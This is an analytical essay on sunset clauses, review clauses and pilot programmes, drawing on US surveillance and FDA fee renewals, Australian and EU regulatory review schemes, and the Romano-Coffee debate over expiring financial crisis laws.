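Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) so that it can hire more staff and review new medicines faster. The authority to collect the fees lasts five years at a time and next expires on 30 September 2027.

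Before each renewal, the FDA and trade associations for the companies it regulates agree on the fees and on what the agency will do in return. The FDA sends Congress a letter listing its performance goals. For example, it aims to decide 90 percent of standard applications for new drug substances within ten months of accepting them for review. Goals like this give both sides figures to argue about at the next renewal. Approval times roughly halved in the programme's first decade.

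Safety is harder to measure than speed. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved shortly before an FDA review deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs, though agency officials disputed their data. The most important safety reform did not come from the fee negotiations. After Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks, Congress used the 2007 renewal to let the FDA order safety studies and label changes for drugs already on the market.

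Congress has renewed the fees every time, and the harm a lapse would do helps explain why. Fees pay for roughly two thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs. Without them the agency would have to lay off reviewers, and companies would wait longer for decisions. Both the agency and the industry therefore fear a lapse, which works much like the "penalty default" that Underhill and Ayres mention. Legislators with other aims know this and try to attach their own provisions to the bill. In 2022 Congress dropped most of these additions, and the president signed the renewal on the last possible day.

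William O. Douglas expected industries to capture their regulators gradually, but here each renewal requires the regulator to negotiate with the firms that fund it. Since 2007 the law has required the FDA to consult patient and consumer groups during the talks, but they don't negotiate the agreement. The arrangement therefore works better for producing regular revisions than for deciding whose complaints count.

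### Surveillance powers that Congress kept renewing

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act less than seven weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set several of its powers to expire at the end of 2005. When it renewed the act in 2006, it made fourteen of the sixteen expiring provisions permanent. The two that kept an end date were among the most disputed. One allowed roving wiretaps, which follow a target who changes phones. The other, Section 215, let investigators obtain a court order for "any tangible thing" relevant to a foreign-intelligence or terrorism investigation. A third temporary power, added in 2004, covered foreign terrorists with no known link to a group or government.

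*Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) lists four further extensions, which kept these powers in force from the end of 2009 to June 2015. Throughout that period, the National Security Agency (NSA) used Section 215 to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Some members of Congress knew about the collection from secret briefings but could not discuss it openly. The public learned of it in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents that revealed it.

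In January 2014, before the next deadline, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog, reported that it had found no terrorist threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. In May 2015 a federal appeals court held that Section 215 did not permit the bulk programme. The powers expired on 1 June, and a day later Congress restored them with new limits and ended the bulk collection. The expiry date made legislators act, but it took a leak to uncover the problem after four earlier deadlines had failed to do so.

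Congress failed to renew the three powers in 2020, and they expired on 15 March. The House had passed a three-year renewal with modest reforms, but the two chambers never agreed on the same text, according to EFF, a digital-rights group. A clause in the law let officials keep using the powers for investigations that had already begun and for offences committed before that date. For new cases, the law on business records returned to its narrower 2001 form, which covered only transport and other common carriers, hotels and similar places, storage facilities, and vehicle rental firms.

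Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has had a longer run of renewals. It lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of US phone and internet companies. A special court approves the general procedures once a year instead of ruling on each target. Congress first tried a similar power in an August 2007 law that lasted 180 days. It enacted Section 702 in July 2008, some months after that law expired.

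Every renewal since then has set a new end date, and amendments to the power have usually come with renewals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). The 2024 renewal banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target and tightened supervision of the FBI's searches. But it also added drug trafficking to the purposes of collection and widened the range of companies that must help. An amendment to require a warrant before officials search the data for Americans' communications failed in the House on a 212–212 tie.

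When Section 702 came up for renewal again in 2026, legislators could see that the FBI's searches for Americans' data had fallen from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The count had already more than halved in 2023, before Congress passed the 2024 reforms, so supporters of renewal could credit those reforms with only part of the decline. Reason's *Trump Backs Section 702 Reauthorization After Once Calling To 'KILL FISA'* (2026) instead stressed that searches had risen by more than a third since 2024. Neither figure measures how many searches were improper or how many helped to stop an attack.

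According to the government, more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under the power (Michigan Public, 2026). This is a good reason to doubt that the country should do without it. It is weaker evidence on whether agencies should need a warrant for the small share of searches that concern Americans, the question that divided Congress, because it doesn't show how much they would lose under that requirement.

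### The independent counsel

In 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered the firing of the prosecutor who was investigating him over Watergate. Congress responded in 1978 with a law that had a panel of judges appoint an independent counsel to investigate senior officials when the attorney general requested one. The attorney general could remove the counsel only for good cause. The law was set to expire after five years, and Congress renewed it in 1983 and 1987.

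The independent counsel law lapsed in December 1992, after Republicans angry at the long Iran-Contra investigation blocked its renewal. While the law was lapsed, Attorney General Janet Reno used her own authority to appoint Robert Fiske to investigate President Bill Clinton's property dealings. When Congress revived the law in 1994, a panel of judges replaced Fiske with Kenneth Starr, whose inquiry spread to other matters and led to Clinton's impeachment in 1998.

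By the next expiry date, in June 1999, independent counsels had investigated a president from each party. The Senate held hearings on the cost and length of about twenty investigations, and on the lack of anyone to restrain the prosecutor. Reno, who had supported the law in 1993, now opposed it, as did Starr. Congress let the law expire, and the Justice Department issued rules under which the attorney general can appoint a special counsel.

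This comes closest to what advocates of sunset clauses hope for. Legislators had two decades of experience with the statute, and witnesses changed their minds because of it. The expiry date also spared legislators a repeal vote, which opponents could have portrayed as protecting corrupt officials. A lapse was tolerable because the attorney general had been able to appoint an outside prosecutor without the statute during the gap after 1992.

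The decision brought back the problem of 1973, because under the new rules the prosecutor again depends on an official whom the president can dismiss. The old law also allowed pending investigations to continue after it expired, and the inquiry into Henry Cisneros, a former housing secretary, ended only in 2006.

### Lapses that few people wanted

Other laws expired while majorities, or something close to them, supported keeping them in some form. An accidental lapse of this kind differs from the end of the independent counsel law, even though both follow from inaction. Three US laws have lapsed this way since 2023:

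| Law | Expiry date | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical facility security programme | 27 July 2023 | Let it lapse |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | 30 September 2025 | Let it lapse for six weeks, then extended it to 30 January 2026 |
| | 30 January 2026 | Let it lapse for a few days, then extended it to 30 September |
| | 30 September 2026 | Extended it to 11 December |
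| Section 702 | 20 April 2026 | Extended it to 30 April |
| | 30 April 2026 | Extended it to 12 June |
| | 12 June 2026 | Let it lapse, with existing court orders still in force |

**Chemical plants.** The chemical programme began in 2006 with a three-year limit and required sites that held dangerous chemicals to protect them against theft and attack. In 2013 government auditors estimated that officials might need seven to nine years to review the sites' security plans. In 2014 Congress rewrote the law and extended it for four years.

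In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 for another extension. Senate leaders tried to pass it by unanimous consent, the quick procedure for uncontroversial bills, but Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. He doubted that the programme was worth keeping and wanted a check on whether it duplicated other programmes. One senator can't defeat a bill this way, but he can force the leaders to spend several days of debate on it, and they didn't set aside the time. Two years later Congress had still not restored the programme.

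The lapse ended compulsory inspections at about 3,200 sites. Inspectors had been making about 160 visits a month and found at least one security gap on more than a third of them. At those rates, a year without inspections means about 1,900 missed visits, including more than 600 on which inspectors would have found a gap. Officials also lost the power to check the names of people with access to the chemicals against a terrorist watchlist. These figures measure lost activity rather than harm, since companies may fix some gaps anyway and most gaps will never lead to an attack. If the programme prevented very rare disasters, a few years without an attack would not show whether it had worked.

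**Cyber threats.** The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act encourages companies to tell the government and one another about attacks and vulnerabilities. It shields this sharing from liability and antitrust law, among other safeguards. It passed with overwhelming support from both parties and ran for ten years, as Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) recounts. It was due to expire on the same day as the government's annual funding. When Congress failed to agree on new funding, the government shut down and the law lapsed too.

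Before the deadline, WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire* (2025) cited a rise in the number of threat indicators and defensive measures that the Department of Homeland Security shared with companies, from 300,000 in 2017 to 12 million in 2020. Ending the comparison in 2020 makes the program look better, because sharing then declined. In 2024 the department's inspector general found that sharing through its automated system had fallen by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022, a drop that a serious ten-year review would have tried to explain.

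The first lapse seems to have had a limited effect on data sharing, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September*. The February 2026 extension applied retroactively to the original expiry date, so companies that had kept sharing were legally protected, though they could not have been sure of this at the time. If companies come to expect retroactive renewal, short lapses will do less harm, but the deadline will also put less pressure on Congress.

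That extension changed only the law's end date, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026*. It is a clear example of routine renewal, in which legislators meet the deadline without using the chance to reconsider the law. Rand Paul, who now chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law, has held up a longer renewal because he wants protections for free speech in it, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

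In November, 35 business associations asked congressional leaders to keep a provision in the annual defence bill that would extend the cyber sharing law to 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House had already passed the provision, which would also update the law's definitions to cover AI. A bill on frontier AI would extend the law as well.

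Disagreement within the majority party blocked a longer renewal of Section 702 in April 2026. Republican defectors defeated five-year and eighteen-month renewals, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). The House then passed a three-year version with new penalties for misuse, but the Senate would not accept the ban on a government digital currency that hardliners had attached. Congress settled for an extension to June, which passed the House by 261 votes to 111.

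Negotiations on a longer renewal stopped when President Donald Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing-finance official, to run the Office of the Director of National Intelligence temporarily. Shutt reported in *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* that Democrats did not trust Pulte with the power, and Republicans replied that his appointment was a separate matter. In the Texas boards' case, a leader had used an expiry date to demand unrelated laws. This dispute was at least about who would use the power, which is sensible to reconsider, but a committee reviewing the program's past performance would not have raised it.

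Collection under Section 702 continued after 12 June. Under the transition rules, court orders already in force remain valid until they expire, and companies keep their duty to cooperate and their protection from lawsuits for as long as those orders last, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The court reportedly gave its yearly approval in March, so collection can go on until 17 March 2027.

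Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026) reported that some telecommunications carriers had indicated before the lapse that they might stop taking part. But in November Jay Clayton, by then director of national intelligence, testified that the lapse had caused no substantial fall in the number of communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. He still wanted a quick renewal in case companies began to refuse. His testimony shows that the transition rules worked for five months, but not that the country can do without the power, because agencies were still using it.

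The actual reversion point comes in March, when, without a new law, the government will generally need an individual court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The agencies had 349,823 targets in 2025. The court would have to approve about 960 a day to cover that many in a year, so most of the collection would presumably end. In June two Republican committee chairmen urged the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. A lapse may shift the decision to the executive, as with the Texas plumbing board.

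By early December Congress had still not restored the power. Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that some senior Democrats wanted to do so before January, when both chambers change hands. Supporters of a warrant rule expected to be stronger in the new Congress, so they had good reason to wait. They also feared that leaders would put the renewal in the defence bill, where it would pass without a separate vote on warrants. The campaign group Demand Progress and 26 others wrote to congressional leaders to oppose this (Demand Progress, *Privacy Advocates to Congress*, 2026).

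The transition rules protect the public from an abrupt loss of intelligence, but they also made this standoff easier to sustain by letting legislators miss the deadline without consequences. The sponsors of an end date have to decide how much of that protection to give up for more pressure on legislators to act on time.

### Israel's temporary laws and the limits of chosen cases

Counting all the temporary laws that a legislature passes is a useful check on such stories. In *Temporary legislation, better regulation, and experimentalist governance*, Bar-Siman-Tov (2018) found that temporary laws in Israel rose from 3.49 percent of all laws enacted in the first Knesset, elected in 1949, to 15.41 percent in the nineteenth, which sat from 2013 to 2015.

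Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) reports that most of the temporary laws in the study had expired, and concludes that such laws may be a useful way to end policies. This contradicts the common belief that legislatures almost always renew them. But a high rate of expiry doesn't show that legislators weighed the evidence. A law may end because the emergency has passed, a permanent law has replaced it, or the government fell and nobody renewed it. To find out whether evidence mattered, a researcher would have to compare what legislators knew about each law with how they voted, for renewed laws as well as expired ones.

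The reason for the end date probably matters too. Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit (2019), in *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation*, distinguish temporary laws that suit the problem from those that serve political purposes, and they argue against making a law temporary merely to win agreement. If the founders chose an end date only because they could not agree on anything longer, they may never have settled what evidence would justify renewal, and legislators deciding whether to renew can then do little except resume the original argument.

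The American cases cannot show how often each of these outcomes occurs. They are well known because people fought over them, while hundreds of quiet renewals left no such record. None of them can be compared with an identical law that had no end date, so nobody can tell how much of the 2015 surveillance reform would have followed from the Snowden leak alone. Their classification also depends on the date, since the independent counsel law was an example of deadlock in 1993 and Section 702 was an example of reliable renewal until June 2026. A single case can still refute a general claim, however. One programme ended within days despite a House vote of 409 to one in its favour, which counts against the claim that a popular law is safe from its own expiry date.

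## Regulations that expire or must be reviewed

Ministers and agencies make thousands of regulations under powers delegated by a legislature, so researchers can count outcomes instead of relying on a few famous disputes. The body that wrote a regulation can usually renew it without a vote in the legislature, which gives opponents fewer chances to demand concessions in return for renewal than they have with a statute. But the officials who decide whether to keep a regulation are often the ones who administer it.

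### Australia's ten-year rule

Most federal regulations in Australia expire after about ten years under the Legislation Act 2003. According to Ramesh (2018), in *Bills Digest No. 11, 2018–19*, each regulation ends on the first 1 April or 1 October once ten years have passed since its registration. One registered on 5 May 2010, for example, would have ended on 1 October 2020.

Before that date, the responsible agency reviews the regulation. It can let the regulation lapse, remake it with or without changes, or ask either House of Parliament to keep it in force by resolution. If the agency needs more time, the attorney-general can postpone the date by six or twelve months. A 2018 bill proposed allowing postponements of up to two years.

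An official committee reviewed the scheme in 2017, as the act required. By that May, 2,024 regulations had appeared on the attorney-general's lists of forthcoming expiries. Argument, in *Is ‘Sunsetting’ Limping Off into the Sunset?*, quotes the committee's figures on what became of them:

| Outcome by May 2017 | Regulations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lapsed | 413 | 20% |
| Actively repealed | 340 | 17% |
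| Replaced | 462 | 23% |
| None of these | 809 | 40% |

Of the 1,215 regulations in the first three rows, 62 percent ended without a replacement. That is about three times the share of state boards and laws that ended after the American reviews Baugus and Bose collected. But many of the Australian rules were probably out of use already, since even those made before 1930 remained law until April 2015. Some of the 809 may not have reached their expiry dates.

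The figure for replacements counts rules that agencies improved and rules they merely copied, without distinguishing them. Argument, a former legal adviser to the Senate committee that scrutinises regulations, gives an example of copying. In March 2017 a minister remade a maritime safety code of more than 200 pages, unchanged, about a week before it would have expired. The new code was to last two years while a working group finished its review. In the same month the Attorney-General's Department, which runs the expiry scheme, had to replace its own directions on government legal work before it had settled their content. It had already postponed their expiry by a year.

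The scheme worked better for the copyright regulations. They also needed a year's delay, but the government published a draft, consulted widely and took account of the comments before replacing the regulations.

Several of the largest sets of rules have left the scheme. In 2016 the government exempted the Migration Regulations, which were due to expire in 2018, and instead required the department to review them every ten years. The department does not have to publish the review or act on it. The minister argued that remaking the regulations would be expensive and would create uncertainty for millions of visa holders, and that frequent amendments already kept them up to date. One counterargument is that if the regulations really were up to date, remaking them should not take much work. This addresses the cost well but the uncertainty less well, because even a light revision may need transitional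 rules for people whose applications are pending.

The government then exempted the Corporations Regulations in 2017 and several sets of workplace regulations in 2019. Civil aviation safety rules had been exempt from the start. According to Argument, officials expected rewriting them to take two years, but the work was still unfinished more than twenty years later.

Path dependence helps explain these exemptions. The more that people have arranged their affairs around a set of rules, the more harm its expiry could do and the stronger the case for exempting it. An expiry scheme may therefore be best at removing rules that hardly anyone uses. Ministers often amend the exempted rules, but the Senate committee did not regard piecemeal amendment as a substitute for periodic scrutiny of the whole.

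The 2017 committee also rejected a general expiry rule for Acts of Parliament because it would strain resources without enough benefit to justify it, according to the Australian Law Reform Commission's *Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (2023).

### New deadlines for old rules

The Australian scheme gave older regulations staggered expiry dates, starting ten years after the scheme began. The US Department of Health and Human Services tried to move faster. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of Donald Trump's first term, it published a rule under which most of its regulations would expire unless the department assessed them in time. The department would have five years to assess the oldest ones. Regulations with a significant economic effect on many small businesses would also need a fuller review.

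The Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 already required agencies to review regulations of this last kind within ten years, but a regulation stayed in force if they didn't. Under the 2021 rule, it would have expired, so a useful regulation could have lapsed just because the department hadn't reviewed it in time.

The department had about 18,000 regulations. Assessing each one separately would have meant finishing about 14 every working day for five years, although staff could have assessed related ones together. Santa Clara County in California and several non-profit groups sued in March 2021, before the rule took effect. The Biden administration postponed the rule and withdrew it in May 2022, so nobody found out whether the threat of expiry would have led to careful reviews or hurried ones.

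Britain had a similar experience after it left the EU. A bill introduced in September 2022 would have ended most remaining EU-derived regulations at the end of 2023 unless ministers acted to keep them. While the bill was in Parliament, the official count of affected laws rose from about 2,400 to more than 3,700, so legislators could not have known everything they were ending. In May 2023 the government replaced the general expiry date with a list of about 600 laws to revoke, so any law that officials had overlooked would stay in force.

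President Trump returned to the idea in April 2025 with an executive order on energy regulation. It required ten agencies to adopt expiry dates but exempted permitting regimes, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Sunsets 53 Regulations in Response to April Executive Order* (2025). A regulation expires on its date unless the agency extends it. The agency must first invite comments on the regulation's costs and benefits, and may extend it only if it finds an extension warranted.

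The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate electricity and gas markets, applied the order cautiously. It chose 53 regulations that it considered "outdated, seldomly used, or duplicative" (quoted in Gibson Dunn's *In Response to Executive Order, FERC Phases Out 53 Regulations*, 2025). They would lapse after a year unless FERC extended them by up to five years. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Streamlines Rules with Sunset Provisions* described the practical change as "not much" for two types of filing.

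FERC tried to set expiry dates for 53 regulations through a direct final rule, a fast procedure for changes that an agency expects nobody to oppose. If someone sends a significant objection, the agency withdraws the disputed part and decides it through the ordinary process. FERC withdrew the expiry date for a regulation on smart electricity grid standards after one objection, as it explained in *Implementation of the Executive Order Entitled “Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting To Unleash American Energy”* (2025). The other 52 regulations expire on 5 December 2026 unless FERC extends them.

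The Department of Energy was slower and met more resistance, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating*. The order gave agencies until September 2025 to comply, but the department did not issue its rule until May 2026. The rule would have put one-year limits on 21 parts of the department's regulations. Some looked obsolete, such as the guidelines on whether Yucca Mountain was a suitable site for nuclear waste, but others did not, such as the protections for contractors' employees and the procedures on research misconduct. After objections, the department withdrew the rule on 9 July, four days before it would have taken effect. An identical proposal remained pending under the ordinary procedure.

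One commenter objected that the regulations could expire even if the department never held the promised consultation. A US agency must normally invite comments and give reasons before it repeals a rule, but if the rule has an expiry date, an administration that dislikes it may be able to end it by waiting. Unless a court intervenes, the lapse of a regulation therefore favours whoever controls the agency at the time, rather than whoever can block a bill.

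### Duties to review

A review clause avoids the risk that a regulation will lapse by accident, but it gives nobody much reason to do the review on time or act on its findings.

The EU relies mainly on review clauses. In 2016 the European Parliament, the Council of member governments and the European Commission agreed to consider including one in each new law and to leave enough time for evidence to accumulate before the review. A typical clause, like the one in the EU's AI Act, requires the Commission to evaluate the law and report by a set date. Since the Commission normally also has the sole right to propose amendments, it largely controls what happens after a review.

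The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, examined this system in 2018. It thought the Commission's evaluations compared well with those of most member states, but found that review clauses were often unclear about what kind of evaluation was due and when. Some evaluations were late or missing, and others had poor data or did not explain their methods properly. The Parliament and the Council seldom responded formally to the reports they received.

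Even a frank evaluation may change little. In 1996 an EU directive gave firms that invest in a database a new property right in its contents, to encourage the industry. The directive required the European Commission to report on it every three years. The first evaluation appeared in 2005, several years late, and concluded that the right had no proven effect on the production of databases. An industry directory listed 3,095 databases from EU countries in 2004, up from 3,092 in 1998. Publishers told the Commission that the right was crucial to their business, and it stayed in force. The Commission did not publish another evaluation until 2018.

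If the database right had been due to expire in 2005, publishers would have had to win a vote to keep it. They might well have won, since they were better organised than the people who would have benefited from its expiry, but they would have had to answer the evidence against it. Under the review clause, it was enough that nobody proposed repealing it.

Britain has moved from expiry towards review. In 2011 the government told departments that new domestic regulations that burdened business should be reviewed after five years and expire after seven. A 2015 act required ministers to provide for a review every five years or explain why they had not, but it did not require an expiry date. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which checks the government's assessments of regulation, has complained that departments leave many of these reviews undone.

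In Australia, about half of the new principal Acts longer than ten pages passed between 2020 and 2022 had a review clause, according to the Australian Law Reform Commission. The Commission notes that there is generally no means of enforcing the duty to review. This may be part of the clauses' appeal, because a minister can agree to a review to satisfy a critic without putting the law at risk.

The Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 took away the British prime minister's power to call an early election at will. The House of Lords wanted fixed terms to lapse after the 2015 election unless both Houses voted to keep them. The government offered a review as a compromise, and the final act required the prime minister to arrange for a committee to examine it in the second half of 2020.

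Parliament repealed the act in March 2022, about a year after the committee reported, but mainly for reasons that predated the review. In autumn 2019 the act repeatedly stopped Boris Johnson from calling an election, until Parliament passed a special law to allow one. Both main parties then promised repeal in their manifestos. The government published its draft repeal bill in December 2020, when the committee had barely begun work, so the committee mostly helped examine what would replace the act.

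The expiry date that the Lords wanted might not have worked any better. Parliament would have had to decide whether to keep the act soon after the 2015 election, when it had been through one ordinary term without a crisis, and the most useful evidence didn't come until 2019.

### What the Bertelsmann study found

Wegrich, Shergold and colleagues (2005) wrote *Effectiveness of sunset legislation and review clauses* for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. They reviewed earlier research and surveyed practice in nine countries and the EU. They found that neither sunset legislation nor review clauses had done much to reduce the burden of regulation, and that neither was clearly better than the other.

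Their explanation is that an approaching expiry date prompts a regulation's supporters to organise. A regulation usually has supporters in the ministry that runs it, the specialist agencies and the affected interest groups. These supporters formally have to make the case for keeping it, but officials whose job is to reduce regulation in general have no equally committed allies in each field.

The standard used to evaluate a regulation also favours its supporters. Wegrich and colleagues distinguish benefits, such as fewer accidents at work, from costs, such as the time firms spend on paperwork. Evaluations mostly assessed whether a regulation achieved its own goals. Specialists in the field know most about this and usually support the regulation. Wegrich and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluations also measure costs, and that governments build up the offices that would use the results.

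The study explains convincingly why most regulations survive, but its only test of the clauses is whether they lighten regulation. According to the study, legislators usually adopted such clauses for other reasons, either because they were unsure how a policy would work or because they needed votes for a controversial bill. A review that led to a stricter and more effective safety rule would have helped legislators who were unsure about the policy, without reducing any burden.

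The study also appeared too early to draw on experience with Australia's federal scheme, which had begun only that year. According to its summary, only American states had adopted comprehensive expiry regimes. This seems to overlook the four Australian states that, as Argument notes, had introduced automatic expiry for regulations from the 1980s onwards.

### Should laws made after a crisis expire?

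Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, thinks that financial laws passed in a crisis should normally expire. In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, she argues that legislators cannot wait to understand a crisis, because voters and the press demand action at once. They therefore adopt proposals that someone has been promoting for years, often for a different problem. Once the law has passed, the many veto points in the US system make it hard to correct.

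Her main example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed accounting scandals at several large companies. It required outside auditors to check companies' internal controls. Congress had copied this requirement from a law on bank supervision without asking whether it suited companies of every size. It took eight years to exempt even the smallest firms. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US response to the global financial crisis, left many details to regulators. It called for 400 new rules and 87 studies, and by its first anniversary regulators had missed 104 deadlines.

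Romano argues that rules need later review even when experts write them at a calmer pace. Her example is the Basel accords, the international standards for how much capital banks must hold. The accords let banks hold less capital against mortgages and government debt, which encouraged banks around the world to buy the same assets. In her view, the deeper problem is that firms respond to each new rule in ways nobody can predict.

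Romano proposes an expiry date five or six years after enactment. The original law would state the criteria for judging it, such as whether banks had become safer and whether small businesses paid more for credit. A panel of independent experts, appointed by Congress and the president, would recommend repeal, renewal or revision. If the congressional committees did not act within a set time, the panel's recommendation would go to a vote automatically, so a committee could not prevent a vote. The law could still lapse if the two chambers disagreed or the president vetoed the bill.

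John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, rejects the idea in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012). He argues that a crisis is one of the few times when ordinary investors pay enough attention to overcome the financial industry's influence. Five years later, the public has moved on but the industry is still there, so a review would tend to weaken the law. He also thinks that regulators correct excessive rules fairly quickly as they put a law into practice, and that the greater danger is passing too little reform in the first place.

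Romano answers that organised groups are active on both sides even in quiet times. Labour unions, public pension funds and lawyers who sue companies lobby for stricter rules, and businesses often disagree among themselves. She argues that one group would find it harder to dominate hearings in Congress than technical work inside an agency. She also accuses Coffee of contradicting himself by describing regulators both as too close to the industry and as able to repair bad laws.

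The last charge is unfair. Regulators under pressure from an industry could well remove both costly mistakes and useful protections, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which they were removing. Romano's point about organised groups is stronger, but it does not settle who would have the advantage in a particular renewal. Unions and pension funds have many other concerns, whereas a bank's lobbyists can follow one provision for years.

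Coffee also complains that Romano demands evidence for Sarbanes-Oxley but offers none for expiry dates. Romano points to the reviews of state agencies, which she considers successful on balance, and to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a federal agency that Congress has repeatedly renewed. Neither example fits well. Most state reviews concerned small bodies, and none of the terminated agencies was a major one. The commission stayed open after its authorisation ran out in 2013, so its end date did not work as a sunset clause.

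Later events partly support both sides. In 2018 Congress relaxed Dodd-Frank with votes from both parties, although the act had no general expiry date. Among other changes, it raised the size at which a bank automatically faced the strictest supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. The relaxation came after eight years, which is slow but not the near-permanence Romano feared. It also favoured banks after public attention had faded, as Coffee would have expected.

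Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve, in its own review, partly blamed the looser supervision that followed the 2018 law. The bank had also managed its risks badly, and nobody can show that the old rules would have saved it. But the episode is a reason not to assume that legislators' second decision will be better than their first just because they have had more time to learn.

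The choice should also depend on how much harm a lapse would do. If Dodd-Frank had faced expiry in 2015 or 2016, a Democratic president and a Republican Congress could each have threatened to let the whole act lapse to win concessions, as Dan Patrick did with the Texas Medical Board. Romano's best argument is for a compulsory decision based on independent evidence. Congress could require such a decision without letting the law expire if it failed to agree. For example, it could guarantee a vote on the panel's recommendations while the existing rules stayed in force.

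### Expiry that depends on the evidence

Manns (2025) points out in *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets* that US agencies estimate the costs and benefits of a regulation before they adopt it, when they have to guess how people will respond. They seldom repeat the estimates afterwards, when they would know much more.

Manns proposes regular independent reviews of the regulations with the largest economic effects. He considers giving this job to Congress's audit office, the White House office that reviews regulations, the agencies themselves or a new body, but prefers the inspectors general, the internal watchdogs that already investigate waste and misconduct in each agency. If an inspector general found that a regulation did more harm than good, the agency would have to withdraw it, change it or justify it with a new analysis.

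Despite its name, this contingent sunset is closer to a review clause with a duty to respond. An unfavourable finding would not end the regulation by itself, because the agency could defend it. This makes the proposal safer than the 2021 health rule, under which a regulation could have ended because officials were too busy to review it. But an agency determined to keep a regulation might simply produce a more favourable analysis. Much would depend on who judged whether the new justification was good enough.

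Measuring costs and benefits afterwards is especially hard when a regulation is meant to prevent rare disasters. Suppose a rule costs $100 million a year and prevents a disaster that would otherwise happen once every fifty years on average and cause $10 billion in damage. The rule's expected benefit is $200 million a year, twice its cost. But even without the rule, the chance of no disaster in ten years is about 82 percent. An evaluator who compared the decade before the rule with the decade after it would probably see $1 billion in costs and no difference in disasters. To find the benefit, the evaluator would have to estimate the underlying risk, much as the agency did when it wrote the rule.

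The reviewer's independence is another weak point. Inspectors general work inside the executive branch, and President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025. Most of their staff are auditors and investigators, so their offices would also need economists to do this work well. Manns suggests a pilot study of such reviews to provide evidence on whether to extend them across the executive branch.

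## Pilot programmes

When a regulation already applies to a whole country, an evaluator has to guess what would have happened without it. A pilot programme reduces the guesswork and lets the government see results before it commits. But governments learn little from many pilots, and some pilots become lasting programmes before anyone knows whether they work.

### What makes a pilot informative

In *Trying It Out*, Jowell (2003) reviews the British government's use of pilots. He uses "pilot" only for a rigorous early evaluation of a policy, made while the government can still adjust it. Some pilots test whether a policy works, and others test how best to deliver it. A pilot designed for one purpose may not serve the other, so officials need to state the purpose at the start.

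The New Deal for Lone Parents, which gave single parents on benefits a personal adviser, shows why a pilot also needs a comparison group. It began in eight areas of Britain in 1997. Officials used digits in people's National Insurance numbers, which are effectively random, to decide whom to invite first. The people not yet invited formed a comparison group that showed what would have happened without the scheme. Evaluators estimated that the scheme led to only about 20 percent of the jobs participants found. Without the comparison, the government might have credited it with all of them.

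Evaluators should choose the main measure in advance. If a policy has no effect and they test twenty unrelated outcomes at the usual 5 percent threshold, the chance that at least one will look significant is about 64 percent.

A pilot also has to be large enough to detect the policy's effect. Suppose a new way of paying hospitals really saves 1 percent, but chance differences between patients give the estimate a standard error of one percentage point. To be 95 percent confident of any saving at all, evaluators need an estimate of at least 1.6 percent, which they would get only about a quarter of the time. A sample six times as large would raise their chances to about 80 percent. Evaluators can also miss an effect by measuring it too early. Researchers told Jowell's panel about pilots that had wrongly suggested failure because they measured a policy before it was fully established.

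The last requirement is a decision rule, which sets out what results would lead the government to extend, change or drop the policy. Jowell thought governments would hedge any definition of success with so many caveats that it would become meaningless. He suggested they announce in advance when they will publish the results. That makes it harder to hide poor results, but ministers can still decide afterwards what counts as success.

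### Equal treatment and consent

A pilot deliberately treats similar people differently, which can conflict with equality before the law. Lawyers call a law that sets up a pilot "experimental legislation". The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás judges it by the principles of legal certainty, equal treatment and proportionality. People need to know which rule applies to them and for how long. The unequal treatment needs a good reason, such as learning whether a rule works, and should go no further than that reason requires. She argues that poor design is therefore a legal problem as well as a scientific one. A government can hardly justify unequal treatment as a way to learn whether a rule works if the pilot can't show whether it does.

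Doménech Pascual (2021), in *Los experimentos jurídicos*, also treats equality as a limit on legal experiments, along with free competition. He considers whether participants' consent can justify the difference in treatment. Consent seems a good answer to a participant who complains, but a weak one to a competitor who never agreed to let a rival operate under lighter rules.

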